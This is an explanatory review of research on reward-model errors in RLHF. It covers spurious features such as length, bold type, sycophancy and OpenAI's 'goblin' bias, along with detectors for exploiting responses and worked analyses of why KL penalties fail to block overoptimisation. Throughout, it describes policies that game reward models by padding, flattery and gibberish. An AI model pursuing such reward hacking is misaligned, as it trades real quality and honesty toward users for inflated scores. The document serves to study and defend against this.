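Translating the summaries caused more errors than translating the posts. A preference for length can't easily explain this, because both summaries in a pair were translated and the longer one would usually still be longer. This makes the result cleaner evidence that unfamiliar responses cause errors, although it comes from one older model and one task.

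LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the unaltered summaries, though they note that the original labels may no longer apply to badly scrambled text. This suggests that mildly unfamiliar responses are more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, because their scores still differ enough to give the policy a strong incentive, but the ranking is less reliable.

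Two reward models that fit familiar data equally well can also differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared separately trained reward models with the implicit ones that come from training a policy directly on preferences. On data like the training data, the separate model was more accurate in about half of the experiments (52 percent). Both kinds lost accuracy on other datasets, where the separate model was more accurate in over 90 percent of cases. It was also more accurate on responses from another language model, both before and after that model's preference training.

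Neither study tested a reward model that a policy had been optimised against. Translating the summaries lowered the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' model by 6.6 points, while the gap between supported and unsupported responses in PPO training was 9 to 18 points. The models and tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but we would expect figures like these if unfamiliarity causes some errors and optimisation then steers the policy towards the worst of them.

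### Why distance from the data is not enough

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that reward models give random tokens low scores, but that optimisation can find gibberish that outscores good answers. A low average score for unfamiliar text therefore offers little protection, because a policy in training doesn't sample text at random.

A policy can also drift during training without finding responses that the reward overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with known answers. The reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was right. The researchers compared this estimate with the answer key for all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. Answers grew longer without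 earning more reward. However, the run was short, and the judge was not a reward model trained on human preferences.

A reward model's accuracy can recover as training continues. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tracked a reward model's loss on the policy's own summaries, using a gold model for the labels. They trained in cycles, resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy at the start of each one. Within a cycle, the reward rose quickly and levelled off, and then the reward model's loss fell, although the policy was no longer close to where it had started. They also report that a strong form of their method can keep the policy on outputs where a weak reward model is more accurate than it is on its own training data.

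They attribute many of the errors to sharp peaks in the proxy reward. Two responses that say nearly the same thing should have nearly the same true reward. If one scores three points higher, the reward model predicts that 95 percent of labellers will choose it, when about half would. A steep change in the score between similar responses is therefore a sign of error. To discourage steepness, the researchers penalised the size of the policy's gradient during training. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, this raised the win rate against reference answers to 59.2 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for a KL penalty.

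The proof assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. It also doesn't cover errors that extend over a wide range of responses without being steep, such as a reward that rises gently with length. Sharp peaks therefore fit the out-of-distribution explanation better than the spurious-feature one.

### Exploiting responses inside the reward model

If exploiting responses are unlike the reward model's training data, its internal activations might show this even when the final score doesn't. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a reward model and a small classifier to detect the exploits from the activations just before the final score. They tested the classifier on 500 genuine and 500 exploiting responses, all chosen for their high proxy reward, and also asked GPT-4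 to judge the text.

| Measure | Mean for genuine responses | Mean for exploiting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Classifier, reading the activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The researchers selected the proxy rewards to be similar. The useful finding is that the activations contain information about exploitation that the single score does not.

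Beigi and colleagues also tracked the policy's outputs during training. For each prompt, they took the direction in activation space from the rejected response to the preferred one. Responses that exploited the reward model earned high scores without moving far in that direction. These responses grew to 26 percent of outputs in an experiment on sycophancy and 40 percent in one on length. Because only part of the policy's output drifted, an average over all responses would understate the change.

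The classifier in this comparison may partly detect who wrote the text, because the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploiting ones from a trained policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) helps address this confound by comparing exploiting responses with normal ones from RLHF-trained policies, using a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to preference. Across 15 datasets and four language models, the exploiting responses were clear outliers in the reward model's internal representation. The normal ones stayed close to the model's responses before RLHF, so training alone doesn't seem to make a response an outlier.

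Being an outlier doesn't explain why a response scored highly, and Beigi and colleagues themselves blame spurious correlations. Their classifier generalises to some extent. When trained on sycophancy and tested on length exploits, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine response above an exploiting one about 75 to 77 percent of the time. When one of the two kinds was code that gamed its tests, the figure was only 55 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. A classifier that simply measured distance from the preference data should have done better.

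## Why would a reward model reward a feature that is not quality?

A spurious feature can enter a reward model through the labellers, the responses they compared, or the pretrained language model that training started from.

Labellers may like the feature for its own sake. If they choose a confident answer over an equally correct but hesitant one, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will reward confidence, and more labels from the same people won't change that.

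Even when labellers judge only quality, a reward model can learn to reward another feature if the better responses tend to have it. In the earlier example, the more informative answers also happened to be longer.

The pretrained model may also be biased towards some answers before it is trained on any labels. That bias can remain after training if little of the preference data is relevant to it.

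### Why labels may not separate a cause from its companion

Suppose a reward model adds a points to a response for being the more informative of the two and b points for being the longer. In every pair the more informative response is also the longer one, and it wins 60 percent of the time. The gap in score is then always a + b, so the labels fix only the sum:

a + b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The reward model fits the data equally well whether it assigns all 0.405 points to informativeness, assigns them all to length, or splits them in any proportion. More pairs of this kind, however many, wouldn't show which split is right.

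Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are exceptions, in which one response is longer but no more informative and people have no preference between the two. A reward model that scores only informativeness would predict that the longer response wins about 25 of these pairs, while one that scores only length would predict 30. Chance typically shifts the count by three or four, so the labels are only weak evidence for the first model, which is the right one. With 100,000 pairs there would be 5,000 exceptions, and the two predictions (2,500 and 3,000 wins) would be easy to tell apart.

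When the labels are consistent with rewarding either quality or a feature that correlates with it, the network's initial weights and training procedure determine how much the reward model relies on each. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Length is one of the simplest properties of text, so a reward model may well rely on it before learning to recognise informativeness.

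*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful theoretical result. It treats text as the product of hidden spurious and non-spurious variables. Under its assumptions about how the data arise, the non-spurious variables can be identified even without a stand-in measure for the spurious ones. Those assumptions must exclude data like the first example, where the two features always vary together and the labels would be the same whichever one people cared about.

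### How much of the reward gain comes from length?

In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used PPO to train policies based on LLaMA-7B against those models. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. RLCD's creators generated the better and worse responses with different prompts, for example by adding "generate unhelpful outputs" for the worse one, and used no human labels.

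| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and proxy reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that comes from length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

To get the last row, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the proxy reward within each bin. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bins. The rest of the gain came from responses moving to longer bins. With a KL penalty three times as strong, length accounted for 85, 44 and 81 percent of the gain. Stack's share may be lower partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length.

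The preference labels favour longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking the models' predictions during training. On most pairs, the models gave both responses similar scores throughout, so they had learned little from those pairs. The longer response was usually the preferred one in pairs they confidently got right, and mostly the rejected one in pairs they confidently got wrong, so length was one of the few features they had learned well.

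RLCD has the strongest imbalance of the three and no labellers, so human taste for long answers can't be the direct cause there. Nor is the imbalance itself the whole cause. When the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation between length and score vanished on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Something else that goes with length, perhaps detail, was presumably still earning reward. (On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy also fell almost to chance.)

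In a final experiment the researchers threw the reward model away and paid the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, then compared its answers with the reference policy's:

| Win rate against the reference policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
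| Longest of eight reference responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A word count did about as well as the reward model by this measure. The simulated annotators' preference for long answers does not fully explain this, because training for length also changed something besides length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses was longer on average than what the length-trained policy wrote, but it won less often. The researchers note that the longer outputs were often more informative and more useful.

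### Perhaps people want longer answers

If longer answers are more informative, a reward model that scores them higher is partly right, and a policy that lengthens its answers isn't necessarily exploiting the reward model.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, support the objection, using GPT-4 as the judge. They pasted GPT-4's answer three times, which tripled its length and added no information. The tripled answer lost to the original more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details lost too. When they asked for detailed answers, these beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length raises win rates mainly by adding information. However, pasting an answer three times is a crude defect, and a judge might miss subtler padding.

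A correlation between length and reward can also mislead because long responses differ from short ones in more than length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model rewrite responses to change their length and as little else as possible. This changed the scores of several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. They argue that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. This weakens the 98 percent figure for WebGPT as evidence of exploitation, because that calculation attributes to length the effect of any information the extra tokens added.

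Math problems are a cleaner test, because an answer can get longer without becoming more correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares three answers to each of a set of grade-school problems: a wrong one (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model indifferent to length should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. All five models tested failed, but in different directions. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the concise correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but picked the wordy correct answer at a high rate. Several of the newest models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove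 a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gives higher scores to longer responses on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. A reward model can therefore penalise padding and still show a positive correlation with length, which is the confusion Reber and colleagues warn about.

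Length growth remains a problem in current training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a recent open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. Training that rescaled rewards by length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to that of ordinary training. The extra length was evidently not needed for that improvement.

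Rewards based on written checklists, like learned preferences, can make answers longer. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which items about whether something is present carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Longer answers satisfied more of these items.

Human preference for longer answers may also have a limit. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, human raters slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but shrank once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, so this is weak evidence about well-written long answers.

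The objection is right about much of the correlation in the data, since people do want the information that longer answers tend to contain. But giving an answer a higher score for extra tokens that add no information, as the DeBERTa model did, is still an error.

### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because someone can strip the bold type from an answer and leave every word in place. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made 200 such pairs for each of six features. This table compares the results for one open reward model, FsfairX, with the 700,000 pairs in its training dataset:

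| Feature | Share of preferred responses | Share of rejected responses | Wins for the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six rows, the reward model leans the same way as its preference data, which is good evidence that it picked up these features from that data. The 95.5 percent for bold type measures how consistently the model prefers bold, not how strongly, so it does not show that the model greatly exaggerated a small imbalance. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold type decides the winner every time, so best-of-n would pick the bold version of two equally good answers.

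A small amount of data can create such a bias. The list version's win rate rose from 51 to 77.5 percent after the researchers added preference pairs favouring lists, equal to 0.7 percent of a filtered dataset.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether labellers like formatting itself or whether it merely accompanies answers they like. They counted features in a preference dataset, then had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature and asked people to judge the edited pairs. When only one of two answers in the dataset had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. They favoured structure even more clearly in the edited pairs, which suggests that they like structure itself. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of these edited pairs.

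When two responses in the dataset differed in how much jargon they used, people chose the one with more jargon 54.4 percent of the time. That preference weakened in pairs edited so that jargon was nearly the only difference. The reward models still favoured jargon in the edited pairs, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of them. People had probably chosen the answers in the dataset for something that came with the jargon, such as expertise. With 100 edited pairs per feature, these percentages are approximate.

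### Sycophancy

Human labels are a likely source of sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' finding that people labelling a large Anthropic dataset were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis to identify a form of labeller bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. Optimisation then increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the reference policy's high-scoring responses.

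Agreement is different from flattery, though. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, and the reward models chose it no more often. But language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took questions that each model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. They then measured how often the model gave its highest score to the wrong answer. The rate ranged from 24 percent for the best of the five models to 63 percent for the DeBERTa model, and one of the newer models reached 58 percent. The models had already identified the correct answers, so lack of knowledge can't explain these errors.

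### Leanings from the pretrained model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* points out that a reward model may inherit and amplify signals unrelated to preference from the language model's internal representation.

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues put 27 versions of this question to ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence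 higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. The underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early in training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing after roughly a third of the run and never closed. Training on around 100,000 pairs or more removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but models built on Qwen still differed from both.

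These results show that a score can depend on the choice of pretrained model when the preference data contain little information about the question. They aren't evidence that reward models overrate bad responses, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer.

The preference for formatting may also be partly inherited. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold type from a training set, and the resulting reward model still favoured the bold version in 57.5 percent of 200 pairs. Chance would produce a result at least that far from 50 percent about one time in thirty, so this is only weak evidence.

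Fein and colleagues also found that scores rise or fall slightly with how much a response resembles a particular language model's writing. The correlations average about 0.1 and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The source of these correlations is unclear because the same model families supply both the pretrained networks and many of the responses in preference datasets.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a spurious feature in ChatGPT's training. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often, usually in metaphors. Later models used it even more.

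The goblin mentions clustered in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. The instructions alone could explain some of this, so the clustering doesn't prove that a reward caused the mentions.

OpenAI compared answers to the same problem written during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some containing neither. Answers with either word scored higher under the reward for the Nerdy personality in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

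Comparing answers to the same problem matters because a request for a fantasy story, for example, might produce more goblins and also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons. A comparison across problems would then make it look as if the goblins were being rewarded. Scores for different prompts also aren't comparable if the reward model was trained on preference pairs. The consistency across datasets is evidence against random errors on unfamiliar answers, because with random errors goblins should raise the score in some datasets and lower it in about as many others.

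The compared answers also differed in other ways. Those with goblins were probably more playful in general, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Deleting the goblin from an answer and scoring it again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the style. OpenAI does not report such a test, the number of datasets, or the size of the difference in score.

OpenAI also doesn't say how it built the reward. It could have trained a reward model on human choices, or had a language model grade answers against a description of the personality. Without knowing this, nobody outside the company can tell whether the bias towards goblins came from the labellers, the responses they saw or a pretrained model.

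The policy received this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. Some of the policy's outputs then became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI notes that such outputs can also enter preference data. A feature that one reward model rewards by accident could therefore become correlated with good answers in the data used to train the next.

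### Finding rewarded features

Developers usually learn of these features by noticing odd behaviour. Several methods look for them in the reward model directly.

The simplest way to measure which features a reward model rewards is regression. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to label the conversations in Anthropic's preference dataset for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score with the others held constant. Being harmless added 2.09 points. Eloquence added 0.81, down from 1.40 before the reward model was trained on this dataset. The method finds only features on the list, and it can attribute to one of them the effect of an unlisted feature that tends to occur with it.

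Rewriting a text to change one feature gives better evidence of whether that feature affects the score, but language models rarely change just one thing. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with film reviews, after adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. Reber and colleagues instead have the new version rewritten again, so that it starts with a vowel but has no typos. That version also scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. This correction works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions and if those changes don't interact with the feature under study.

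Both methods need someone to think of the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this step by generating explanations for 50 scored pairs and keeping those that pass tests on altered responses. It found six suspect patterns in one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *UNMASK* (2026) searches the labels instead of the model. In a benchmark for reward models, it found length and formatting cues without being told to look for them. It also found a very strong link between apologetic refusals and the preferred answer on safety questions. A strong link doesn't make a feature spurious, though, since refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. On one subset, none of 95 candidate features passed the test, so the subset may have no such cues, or the search may have been unable to express them.

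Researchers can also look inside a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, many of which people can interpret. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did conceding that the user was right, while web addresses lowered it. Removing the corresponding features from the activations reduced these effects but seldom eliminated them, so the features only partly explain them.

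A reader of that post counted web addresses in the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained one, and 199 in which only the preferred response did. This suggests that the penalty came from that imbalance. The same reader argued that the test sentences were unlike anything in the preference data, so they may show how the reward model behaves on unfamiliar text, while its judgements of ordinary responses depend on subtler properties. A feature found with artificial examples can therefore be an out-of-distribution error.

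Labels such as "positive feature" also need careful interpretation. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe each feature from the texts that activate it, and calls a feature positive if its activation correlates with human preference, which would also be true of a spurious feature.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the true reward, so none of these methods can determine it from the reward model alone. They also don't show how a policy will respond, as Reber and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Tracing a feature to its source requires control over training. Christian and colleagues changed the pretrained model and kept the data fixed. Other researchers keep the model fixed and plant a known flaw in the data, for example by mislabelling Sudoku answers.

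## Why does a KL penalty not block either route?

A KL penalty lowers the training objective when the policy differs from the reference policy, but it leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. Producing an overrated response more often therefore still raises the objective, as long as the extra score exceeds the added penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy reward without correcting the proxy.

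### Deriving the best policy under the penalty

The exponential formula for the end point of KL-penalised training follows from a short argument. Suppose the policy moves a little probability from response y2 to response y1. Per unit of probability moved, the average proxy reward changes by r(y1) − r(y2). The penalty changes by β times the difference between the two responses' values of log(π/π_ref). At the optimum no such move can help, so the quantity

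r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

must be the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

In this example, a prompt has four possible responses: an ordinary answer, a better one, the ordinary answer with padding, and a rare, odd one that the reward model badly overrates. The last three columns give the probability of each response.

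| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 60% | 31.5% | 2.8% |
| Better | 1 | 1 | 30% | 42.8% | 10.5% |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0 | 9.99% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Rare | 6 | −2 | 0.01% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| **Mean proxy reward** | | | 0.45 | 0.91 | 4.88 |
| **Mean true reward** | | | 0.30 | 0.39 | −1.44 |

At β = 1, the penalty seems to work. The better response becomes more common, the rare response stays at 2 percent, and the mean true reward rises from 0.30 to 0.39. At β = 0.5, the rare response's probability rises to 77 percent and the mean true reward falls to −1.44.

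The change is abrupt because a policy that always wrote the rare response would have a KL divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is 9.2 points, more than the 6 points of reward for the response. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 4.6 points, which is less than the reward.

If the reward model correctly scored the rare response at −2, the policy at β = 0.5 would have a mean true reward of 0.46. If it also correctly scored the padded response at 0, the mean would be 0.76. Each error therefore lowers the mean true reward, and correcting only the larger one does not remove the loss caused by the other.

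The padded response can cause overoptimisation by itself. When the rare response is scored correctly, the mean true reward peaks at about 0.47 near β = 0.6 and falls to 0.29 at β = 0.25, just below the reference policy's. Gao and colleagues expected spurious features to slow the gains in true reward without reversing them. Here the gains reverse because padding adds more to the score than real improvement does, so under a weak penalty the padded response takes probability from the better one.

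A stronger KL penalty is a poor substitute for more accurate scores. With both errors present, the mean true reward peaks at 0.40, when β is about 1.2. The penalty discourages any change from the reference policy, good or bad, so it limits increases in the probability of the better response as well as the other two.

### Distance from the reference policy and distance from the data

On the out-of-distribution explanation, the risk comes from responses unlike the preference data, but the KL penalty doesn't use the preference data. The penalty is the same for two responses that the reference policy is equally likely to write, even if the data contain hundreds of examples like one of them and none like the other.

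When the preference data come from the reference policy, the two distances are only loosely related. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million times. A dataset of 30,000 pairs has 60,000 responses, so there is about a 94 percent chance that none are of that kind. A policy that always wrote such responses would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, and with β at 0.1 the KL penalty would be 1.4 points. If the reward model overrates these responses by more than 1.4 points, that is enough to make the switch worthwhile.

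The preference data often don't come from the reference policy. In one experiment in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026), the reference policy was Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and the reward model was trained on an existing dataset of safety preferences. In such a setup, the reference policy's own answers may already be outside the reward model's training distribution, so even a KL divergence of zero would not make the reward model's scores reliable.

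A KL penalty also discourages excellent answers that the reference policy rarely writes, even if the reward model's training data include such answers and it may therefore score them accurately. Support-based penalties, such as Dai and colleagues' method of giving unsupported tokens the lowest value, avoid this by measuring how close a response is to the reward model's training data rather than to the reference policy.

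### Why a common feature is cheap to amplify

Exploiting a spurious feature doesn't require rare responses. Suppose 10 percent of the reference policy's answers open with praise for the user's question, and the reward model gives them a small bonus. If the policy raises that share to 50 percent and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is

0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.51 nats

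With β at 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.05 points of reward. Raising a kind of response from 0.01 percent to 50 percent would add 3.9 nats of KL divergence, making the penalty more than seven times as large. The penalty therefore works better against rare errors than common ones.

The exponential formula also gives the bonus needed to raise the share of answers with praise from 10 to 50 percent. That change multiplies the odds by 9, so exp(bonus/β) must equal 9 and the bonus must be 2.2β, or 0.22 points when β is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.22 points corresponds to a predicted 55 percent chance that labellers choose the answer with praise, so a slight preference is enough to put praise in half of all answers. A bonus of 0.5 points, equivalent to a 62 percent preference, would put it in 94 percent.

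Whether this lowers quality depends on which answers carry the feature. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a reward that mixes true quality q with a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

The penalised optimum favours high quality, but it also multiplies the probability of each quality level by the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) over the reference policy's responses of that quality.

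If the feature is equally common at every quality level, the extra factor is the same at each level and cancels. The policy then gets reward for the feature, but quality still rises as it would without the bonus. If the feature is more common in poor responses, as in the four-response example, the factor shifts probability towards them, more strongly as β falls. If the feature is more common in good responses, the factor improves quality.

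That last possibility may not be the usual one, because it requires the spurious feature to correlate with quality in the policy's own responses. A reward model typically learns such a feature because it went with quality in the preference data, but Gans points out that the correlation may not survive a shift between that data and deployment. The formula also only reweights complete responses that the reference policy could have written, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a policy to add praise or padding regardless of the content.

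There is some evidence that tight KL limits do not stop models from exploiting spurious features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that models trained with a smaller KL budget extrapolate more strongly along simple features such as length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled their KL penalty, length still accounted for much of the reward gain.

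### When a tiny KL divergence allows unlimited reward

KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so a policy can behave like the reference policy almost all the time and occasionally write a response whose reward is far too high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a policy gains from this. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus an error, and examine how quickly large errors become rare among the reference policy's responses.

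A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Insurance losses and financial returns are standard examples. A normal distribution has a light tail.

A policy can raise its mean proxy reward by at least one point by writing responses that score above 10 a tenth of the time, or above 100 a hundredth of the time, and so on. The KL divergence of each strategy depends on the tail of the reference policy's score distribution. This table gives it for a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t).

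| Score the responses exceed | Share of the policy's responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.68 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero as the responses become rarer and more extreme. With the light tail, it approaches one nat, so the gain always requires a substantial divergence.

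Kwa and colleagues proved in general that if the reference policy's proxy reward has a heavy tail, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. They also showed that this holds for language models, which build a response token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text.

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't increase it much. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the true reward stays about where it began, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" refers to this lack of improvement, not to terrible answers.

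The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They see more danger when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy loses less reward by letting ordinary quality slip to stay within the limit than by writing fewer exploits.

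The same problem can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

### When a weaker penalty is safe

Kwa and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. As β shrinks towards zero, the mean true reward grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

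The exponential formula shows why independence matters so much. Write V for the true reward and X for the error. The formula multiplies each response's probability by

exp((V + X) / β) = exp(V / β) · exp(X / β)

If X is independent of V under the reference policy, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels. The policy then has the same mean true reward as it would with the same β and an error-free reward model, but the errors increase its KL divergence from the reference policy. If V and X are normal with equal variances, the divergence is twice what it would be without the errors.

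Experiments can partly answer whether real reward models meet these conditions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and a small one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts that they had a Llama chat model write.

The small model's scores for random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

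Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used it for 1 percent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, so the KL penalty would remove the benefit of using it.

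These results suggest light tails, but they come from two old models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They also concern the scores rather than the errors, though Kwa and colleagues think it unlikely that the true reward and the error would both have heavy tails while their sum, the score, had a light one.

It is much harder to believe that the errors are independent of true reward. If they were independent and light-tailed, overoptimisation shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true reward, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that make them worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. In the four-response example, the two overrated responses have true rewards of 0 and −2, while the reward model scores the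 better response correctly.

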